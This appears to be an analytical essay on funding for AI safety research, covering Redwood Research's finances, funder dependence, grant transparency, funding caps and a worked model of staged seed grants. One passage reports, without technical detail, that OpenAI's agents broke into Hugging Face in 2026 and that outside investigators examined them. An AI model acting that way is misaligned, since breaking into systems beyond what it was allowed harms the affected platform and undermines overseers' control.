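Revenue can be misleading for an organisation with a few large grants. American nonprofits generally record an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue when the funder promises it, even if the money arrives in instalments. A team promised $9 million over three years may report revenue of $9 million, then zero, then zero, while spending $3 million every year. Its accounts would show large losses in the second and third years even though nothing had gone wrong.

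Redwood's filings fit this pattern. In 2021 it spent a sixth of what it took in. Open Philanthropy made four early grants to Redwood totaling $9.42 million, which may account for much of that year's revenue. At the end of 2023, Redwood had $8.3 million in net assets, enough for nearly three years at its 2024 rate of spending, so it could go a year without new grants. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in one year, not two as the essay reports, but its liabilities also fell by $3.6 million, so net assets shrank by only $1.8 million.

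Spending did fall, probably in part because Redwood separated from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that it used to run. Nate Thomas, a co-founder of Redwood, said that about a third of roughly $20 million in early funding was for Constellation. The office later became an independent centre, and Open Philanthropy's *Constellation Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* lists $16.75 million in grants paid to it directly. Redwood also shrank. Its 2023 filing lists four technical staff who left that year, and salaries outside its top posts fell from $2.6 million in 2023 to $0.1 million in 2024.

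In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36,566,000 (TNW, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*). The grant is slightly more than Redwood's total revenue over the four years in the table. It would last twelve years at the 2024 rate of spending, or less than three at the 2023 rate. If Redwood records the whole grant at once, its revenue will jump in 2025 and may then appear to collapse again.

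So the $22,060 doesn't show that Redwood's funder abandoned it, but the essay is right that Redwood depends on that one funder. Redwood grew, shrank and can now grow again largely because of the funder's decisions. The funder was also close to Redwood's management. Karnofsky was Redwood's treasurer in 2021 and 2022 and stayed on the board until November 2023. Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy employee, was a director until August 2024. Directors can see far more than a published report would tell them, but if they think a grantee is failing, they are partly judging their own oversight. Both had left Redwood's board before the $36.6 million grant.

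### Paying for outside investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were by then on the staff of METR, the model-testing nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, was working under contract to METR. Redwood contributed one person to this investigation, although press accounts named it as one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in.

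The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But OpenAI decided whether to give them access and on what terms. One reader of the report called those terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access that US government transport accident investigators get.

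METR's situation shows that money isn't the only form of dependence. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR sought donors outside the usual circle, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists $13.6 million of revenue in 2024, against $8.2 million of spending. But METR can test unreleased models only because companies allow it, and it might lose that access if it published a harsh report. A second funder can't fix this, but a law requiring companies to admit investigators could.

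TNW raises a different worry, that funding for scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. A 10% annual payout would be $37 billion a year. If AI shares fell sharply, there would be less money for investigating AI companies, perhaps just when it was most needed.

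Whether the need would rise depends on why the shares fell. After a serious accident, investigators would have more to do and less money to do it with. If AI proved less capable or less profitable than investors had hoped, there might be less to investigate. Even after an 80% fall, a 10% payout would give $7.4 billion a year across all causes, more than three times what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. The greater danger is that an organisation hires 60 people during the boom and has to dismiss half of them afterwards. A multi-year grant paid in advance, or held in cash, protects against this better than a promise of annual support.

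For now, most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the older fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, puts its total for that year at over $1 billion, so other donors supplied roughly a fifth. The link between funding and AI share prices is partly a forecast, although Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that Moskovitz's wealth is already heavily exposed to AI.

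Donors with AI shares also have an interest in what investigators find. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices and is funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times but still ranks it first. The essay makes at least one serious error, putting Coefficient Giving's lifetime total for all causes at $336 million when the true figure is about $7 billion. If its account of SaferAI is right, a funder's stake in a company didn't prevent criticism in this case, though nobody knows what the scores would have been with a different funder.

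Berger defends philanthropy's role mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments move more slowly and, of the companies, that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He said that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that philanthropy can pay for expertise that regulators may later hire. He also denied that Coefficient Giving is an "Anthropic Foundation".

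Berger runs the funder he is defending, but the Hugging Face investigation supports him. Researchers with the right skills were available within weeks, and philanthropy had paid for much of the field they came from. But his argument doesn't explain why so much of the money should come through one philanthropic organisation. UK AISI, a government body, runs a programme with partners that has brought together £27 million for alignment research. This is less than Redwood's single grant, but it is under different control.

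### When nobody checks small grants

Small grants can escape scrutiny because there are so many. The LTFF used to publish detailed payout reports that explained its reasoning, such as the one in which Adam Gleave priced an hour of research. As its workload grew, its chair stopped requiring these reports and put basic details of the grants in a database instead. She hoped individual managers would still write about their grants, but few did. She later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without active encouragement.

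The fund also stopped requiring every grant to be public. Its chair believed that this attracted better applications, and that her managers did more good by making grants than by writing about them. She may have been right about both, but outsiders can't evaluate a private grant. Some people told her they were disappointed by the lack of reports, though the fund later published another payout report. A former manager was sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

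The fund could have reported on a sample of its grants. If a useful write-up takes two hours, covering all 263 grants it made in the year to March 2023 would have taken about 530 hours. Covering a random tenth would have taken about 50. Random selection matters because managers who choose their own examples will tend to write about successes.

Manifund makes much more of its grantmaking public. Anyone can read a proposal, the amount a regrantor gave, the stated reason and any personal ties the regrantor disclosed. But the stated reason only explains why the regrantor expected the project to succeed, and doesn't show how it turned out. Applicants with sensitive plans may also avoid a public platform.

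Small projects can also be hard to stop because, as Gooen argues, no funder takes responsibility for closing them. He describes application rounds that take two to six months. If a five-person team costs $60,000 a month and goes through two more four-month rounds before giving up, the delay costs $480,000 and takes eight months of five people's careers. Gooen wrote his essay quickly and was reporting an impression, so it is unclear how common this is. Some of these teams deserve a second chance, since the first funder may have been wrong.

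Gooen would like funders who make many small grants as experiments to say so at the start, tell teams what would count as success, and quickly stop funding those that fall short. Teams could then learn from a refusal. At present, a rejected team often can't tell whether the funder thought the work was bad, ran out of money or never had time to review it.

### Remedies

For large grants, published evaluations are the cheapest way to hold grantees and funders to account. A $20,000 outside evaluation costs 2% of a $1 million grant but 100% of a $20,000 one, so it makes sense to evaluate only a sample of small grants. An evaluation is most informative if the funder states its questions in advance, as Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI, and lets an outsider publish the answers. Funders often let grantees review a write-up before publication, which catches errors but may also soften the criticism.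 A grantee that sees a frank evaluation as a threat to its other funding will share less with the evaluator.

Having several funders protects a grantee only if it could survive without the largest one. FAR.AI has five principal supporters but may depend mostly on one of them. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy in September 2025. If the $30 million or more that FAR.AI announced includes that whole grant, Open Philanthropy may have supplied as much as 96% of the money. Several funders can also check a grantee less well than one, because each may assume that another is doing it. They could avoid this by choosing one funder to investigate and share its findings with the others.

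A cap on one funder's share of a team's budget would limit the team's dependence on that funder. If the funder may supply at most a fraction s of the budget and the team raises an amount A elsewhere, the largest grant the funder can make is A × s/(1 − s). A team that raises $1 million elsewhere can then receive up to $1 million under a 50% cap, or $4 million under an 80% cap. A new team with no other money gets nothing under either cap, so the rule would need an exception for first grants.

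The cap would also reduce total funding in a field with one dominant funder. In 2025 the other funders in Manifund's list gave about $157 million, so a 50% cap on every grantee would have limited Coefficient Giving to $157 million instead of $409 million, even if the others had backed all the same teams. On the totals expected for 2026, the limit would be about $850 million, much closer to the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give. But $250 million of the other funders' money would come from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI. A strict cap could therefore lead an organisation that investigates OpenAI to seek money from OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder.

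Funders can stop funding an organisation more easily if they make a tie-off grant, a final grant that gives it time to close or find other money. A funder might pay a team's full budget for six months and half of it for another six, which would cost $1.5 million for a team that spends $2 million a year. Staff would have time to find jobs or finish a paper, and another funder would have time to investigate. A grantmaker may also find it easier to refuse a renewal when refusing won't put 15 people out of work next month.

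A tie-off grant, which funds an organisation for a final year, would do less good than a grant to a stronger team, and some organisations would spend the year hoping for new funding. But tie-off grants could protect grantees who criticise their funder, provided the funder commits to them in advance. If staff decide case by case, a grantee may fear losing its final year of funding if it complains publicly. A rule that any team receiving more than half its budget from one funder gets twelve months' notice before that funding ends would remove much of that fear, even in a field where no second funder is ready to take over.

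## Starting small and scaling up what works

A funder can stop weak projects more easily if it plans to do so before it makes the first grant. In staged funding, it makes many seed grants, reviews what the recipients did with them, and gives large grants to the best. Critics object that small grants leave teams below their minimum efficient scale, but defenders can reply that a seed grant is meant to help the funder judge a team and doesn't have to produce much research. This reply holds only if the seed grant is big enough to show which teams are good.

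### An example with $10 million

Suppose a team needs $1 million to do useful research, and a $100,000 grant would all go to fixed costs. Under Plan A, a funder gives $1 million each to ten untested teams. Under Plan B, it gives $100,000 each to 40 teams, reviews them, and gives $1 million each to the six that look best. Both plans cost $10 million, but Plan B's $100,000 grants produce no useful research themselves.

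If returns are heavy-tailed, 5% of teams might be worth 100 units each with full funding and the rest 1 unit each. An untested team is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 units on average. Plan B's 40 seed grants reach two exceptional teams on average. With a perfect review, the funder finds both and gives the other four large grants to ordinary teams, for an average total of just under 204 units. If the review is uninformative, the funder in effect picks six teams at random.

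Returns could also be much more even. If half the teams are worth 5 units and half are worth 6.9, the average is still 5.95, but there is much less to gain from finding the better ones.

| Value of fully funded teams | Plan A | Plan B, perfect review | Plan B, uninformative review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% worth 100, the rest worth 1 | 59.5 | 203.6 | 35.7 |
| Half worth 6.9, half worth 5 | 59.5 | 41.4 | 35.7 |

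The choice therefore depends on how heavy-tailed returns are and how well early results predict later ones. With the heavy tail in the first row, Plan B can do better even with quite a poor review. It does better once 9% of the teams it scales up are exceptional, and choosing at random would give 5%. A review that passes 70% of exceptional teams and 30% of ordinary ones would be good enough, since about 11% of the teams that passed would be exceptional. Scaling up six of the teams that passed would yield about 71 units.

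A thinner tail requires a better review. If exceptional teams are worth 10 units instead of 100, they have to make up 16% of the teams that get large grants. If they are worth only 4, the share has to be 31%, close to the 33% that a perfect review would achieve.

Luck can move the results far from these averages. Plan A has a 60% chance of including no exceptional team, in which case it yields 10 units. For Plan B, with its 40 seed grants, that chance is 13%. A funder that has made ten large grants without a great success therefore can't tell whether it chose badly or was unlucky.

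The example also covers only one round of grants. If the funder has another $10 million the following year, it can back the exceptional teams again, and under Plan B it will have found four times as many. Failed seed grants can also guide later ones. In EA Funds' 2021 payout report, Daniel Eth used this argument for a $135,000 grant to the Legal Priorities Project, a young organisation doing academic legal research. He thought its progress, or lack of it, would provide information about the whole area as well as the organisation.

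### The minimum informative grant

The minimum informative grant is the smallest seed that lets a reviewer tell strong teams from weak ones well enough to justify its cost. It can be much smaller than the minimum efficient scale, but it isn't zero. With $4 million for seeds, the funder in the example could make 80 grants of $50,000 or 16 grants of $250,000. If reviewers learn nothing from a $50,000 grant, the 80 seeds are wasted and Plan B yields 35.7. If they learn everything they need from a $250,000 grant, the 16 seeds find only 0.8 exceptional teams on average, but Plan B still yields 85. On these figures, a fully informative seed is worth funding at up to about $370,000.

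Actual seed grants are often smaller than the ones in the example. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. That might be enough to see whether a theorist has good ideas, but it would reveal much less about a team whose plan depends on several engineers and a large computing budget.

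Several funders can together provide enough seed funding for an informative test. The LTFF gave Rethink Priorities $70,000 in 2021 because Asya Bergal, an LTFF manager, wanted to pay for a year of the new researchers' time and see what they produced. The grant was a quarter of what Rethink Priorities had requested, so the LTFF was relying on other funders to make the test large enough.

A seed grant can show whether a team chooses good problems and whether its central technical assumption holds. It is less useful for judging whether the founder can manage 40 people, because a team of two needs little management. Some plans can't start small. If Resolution is right that AI companies will share their best models only with organisations that have strong security, a $100,000 version of its programme would lack the access it was supposed to test.

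A funder can also limit its losses by paying a grant in stages. In 2021, a committee from several funders awarded Josh Jacobson $106,000 to research practical ways for people doing important work to stay safe and productive. It paid half at the start and made the rest depend on a satisfactory progress report after six months, so the funders would lose only $53,000 if the report was unsatisfactory. But a good report would release only the other half of the original budget, so this arrangement protects against bad projects without expanding very good ones.

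### How little is known about outcomes

Nobody has reliable estimates of how heavy-tailed returns are in AI safety or how well early results predict later ones. One of the few checks on seed grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Sempere searched for public information on the fund's grants at least two years after it made them. He rated 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

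Six of the 23 grants had done better than expected, five had done about as well as expected, and six had disappointed or failed. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Between 48% and 74% of the grants met or exceeded expectations, depending on how those six turned out. He first suspected that they had failed, but when he followed up, he learned that some grantees seemed to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

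Sempere's ratings compare each project with what he thought the fund had hoped for, so they can't show whether the best project was worth twice as much as a typical one or 100 times as much. For example, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere counted this as better than expected, but the videos' value depends mainly on whether they lead people to do or fund useful work, which he considered hard to measure.

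Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work did much better. If that holds generally, a funder can learn a good deal from an applicant's past work and may not need to pay for a seed grant. But relying on past work favours people who could afford to work unpaid.

Success stories don't show how often small grants succeed, because they leave out the grants that failed. If a funder's small grants launched two famous organisations, its success rate would be 5% if it made 40 such grants and 1% if it made 200. Sempere kept most of his evaluations private because a bad public review might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. According to the LTFF's 2022–23 report, 52 grantees had asked the fund not to give a public account of their grants. When Ryan Kidd of MATS partly funded a project to evaluate AI safety organisations, he wrote that he knew of very little public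 analysis of their impact.

Evidence from other fields gives only a rough idea of the tail. Among the British biologists in the Sussex study, the most prolific had published eight times as many papers as the average. That is a much thinner tail than the one in the first row of the table, though paper counts probably understate differences in value.

A funder could learn how well its reviews work by giving some large grants to teams it would otherwise drop. Without these grants, it sees how its favourites do with $1 million but never how the other teams would have done. In the heavy-tailed example, choosing two of the six large grants at random would lower Plan B's yield by about 3% if the review were perfect, because most of the six would go to ordinary teams anyway. With the weak review described above, it would lower the yield by about 18%, but a funder with a weak review also has more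 to learn from these grants.

### Three grantees

Timaeus is the best-documented success. In its 2023 proposal on Manifund, the team proposed to test whether a neural network's internal structure forms in sudden steps, known as phase transitions, during training. It planned to look for these steps in models whose structure researchers already partly understood. When it launched, Timaeus acknowledged that nobody knew how common the steps were or whether they would be a good target for alignment work. In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) named another uncertainty, whether predictions from the underlying mathematics held for realistic models. The seed funding was informative because clearly negative answers to these questions would have been a reason to stop.

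The funding followed results less closely than in Plan B. Manifund reports that SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later in the autumn of 2023, before the six-month project could have finished. Timaeus had already applied to SFF when it wrote the Manifund proposal, so SFF was probably judging the same people and plan with few new results. The $1,557,000 for operating expenses was a clearer second stage. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) dates it to January 2025, when Timaeus had more than a year of work to show. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving gave another $2 million that year. Timaeus then merged into Resolution, which received a $160 million grant. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) estimates that this is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI at its launch.

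Manifund values its early stake in Timaeus at $7.6 million by crediting Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. That is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The stake would be worth more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total, so the programme would have come out ahead even if every other grant had failed. This argument is better than most success stories because it allows for failed seed grants. But the 20% is Manifund's assumption, and if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the stake is worth less than the $5.2 million.

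AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers with advice, coaching and fiscal sponsorship, stopped running its main services. According to its former leader's comments in *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, it ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the LTFF, which had delayed because it was short of money itself. A donor who could have paid for a year of the work held back, assuming the delay meant the LTFF had concerns about the project. The leader was also burnt out by then and no longer wanted funding, but went on to start Ashgro, a charity that later handled money for several SFF grantees. The closure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the work, and a project that stops can still lead to something useful.

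Arkose, which tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals in AI safety, closed in 2025 after a year of applying to every major funder of this kind of work. It had spoken with 311 people since December 2023. Among the 52% who gave feedback straight after their first call, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement. Depending on what the others thought, the share among everyone called was between 41% and 89%. Feedback given right after a 37-minute call is also a weak guide to what someone will do a year later.

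Arkose's funders may have had good reasons to refuse, such as the risk of putting senior researchers off the subject. But Arkose received little feedback, and often none, so the refusals saved money without helping the next founder decide whether to try something similar.

### Whether funders follow the strategy

Ozzie Gooen accepted in 2023 that funding many small organisations could be a legitimate way to find teams worth growing. But he didn't think the funders were using their grants this way, since they neither encouraged new teams to become large nor quickly dropped the weak ones.

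This is a serious problem for Plan B, which depends on 34 of its 40 teams stopping or finding a different purpose. If each of the 34 raised another $100,000 elsewhere and still achieved nothing, the field would lose a further $3.4 million. No single funder can prevent this when teams can apply to several others.

Gooen would rather test new teams inside existing organisations. He also doubted that most growth comes from small start-ups. By his figures, all the companies backed by Y Combinator, a programme for early-stage start-ups, had reached a combined value of $600 billion since 2005, while Apple alone had grown from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion. The comparison relies on hindsight, since an investor in 2005 would have had to know to pick Apple from among the large companies.

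Coefficient Giving says it wants to expand its best grantees. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in May 2026, wrote that its renewals focused especially on "ambitiously scaling-up the best performers". Coefficient Giving has since described a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and this is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four years. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

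These grants resemble the second stage of Plan B, but Coefficient Giving hasn't described a first stage in which many teams compete under known criteria. Redwood's early grants were worth millions, and Coefficient Giving now makes some very large first grants. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Resolution's founders had led research teams before. Their earlier work gave the funder much of the information that a seed grant might have, although a mathematics medal is weak evidence that someone can run an institute.

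Even Resolution's $160 million is an early stage in its founders' plans, since Resolution said at its launch that it was preparing to raise at least ten times its initial funding if it could show that its approach worked. But Coefficient Giving made $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs rather than research results, so meeting those conditions would show that Resolution can spend the money without showing that its research is worth funding.

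A 2026 proposal would spread the stages across many funders. Microgrants would support unusual people and pilot projects, and specialist regrantors would back promising work in fields they know well. Larger grants would then grow in steps as projects met agreed milestones. It also includes prizes for finished work and public reviews of failures. The proposal argues that if billions of dollars arrive quickly, good judgment will be scarcer than money, and funders will crowd around projects that others already support.

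Many of these layers already exist, from BlueDot's rapid grants of a few thousand dollars to Coefficient Giving's grants of several million. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces another $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

The links between the layers are weaker. A good result at BlueDot doesn't oblige anyone at Coefficient Giving to look at the project, and the proposal doesn't explain who should make that happen. The public database that grantmaking.ai is building could help if it recorded the results of earlier grants, including those that failed.

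### Applications, gaps and delay

Staged funding takes more work from both funders and applicants. Plan B requires 40 seed decisions and 40 reviews, while Plan A requires ten decisions. If the leader of each seed team also spends three weeks applying for a large grant, the 40 teams lose 120 weeks of work, and 34 of them don't get one. A funder could avoid much of this by reviewing the seed teams' work instead of asking for new proposals.

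The gap between the seed and the large grant can break up a good team. Suppose a seed lasts six months, the team applies for more after five, and the funder takes four months to decide. The staff then go unpaid for three months, and some will take other jobs. Three more months at the seed's rate of spending would cost $50,000 per team. Plan B's funder could cover its six finalists for $300,000 if it identified them before the seeds ran out.

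Funders have an incentive to leave the gap open because each would rather another paid. A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus suggested repaying small funders when a larger one later supports the same organisation. If a small funder gave $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small funder. This would reward small funders for moving early on projects that Coefficient Giving was likely to want. However, it would also give them a reason to copy Coefficient Giving's preferences, which would weaken one of the main benefits of having several funders.

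Delay matters more to people who expect powerful AI soon. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research, and argues that starting a safety project three months earlier is therefore very valuable. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

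The heavy-tailed example shows roughly how much it matters if seed grants delay the large grants by a year. With a perfect review, Plan B is still better unless the delay destroys more than 71% of the research's value. With the weak review, a loss of 16% is enough to make Plan A better. If powerful AI is ten years away and safety research is useful only until then, a one-year seed stage uses up a tenth of the time, and Plan B is better with either review. If powerful AI is two years away, the seed stage uses up half the time, and Plan B is better only with a very good review.

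Faster procedures shorten the wait between a seed grant and the next grant. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the Transformative AI Fund takes applications from individuals at any time, without an introduction. Lightcone Commons has quarterly rounds, so a team that had just finished a seed project might not have to wait long for the next round. A funder can also give large first grants to people with strong records and seed grants to people it doesn't know.

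However, large first grants can leave fewer people available to start new teams. Resolution acknowledges that the field is short of researchers experienced enough to found teams, and that it may be recruiting those same people. It also doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. If other large organisations do the same, a funder that later wants to try 40 new teams may struggle to find people to lead them.
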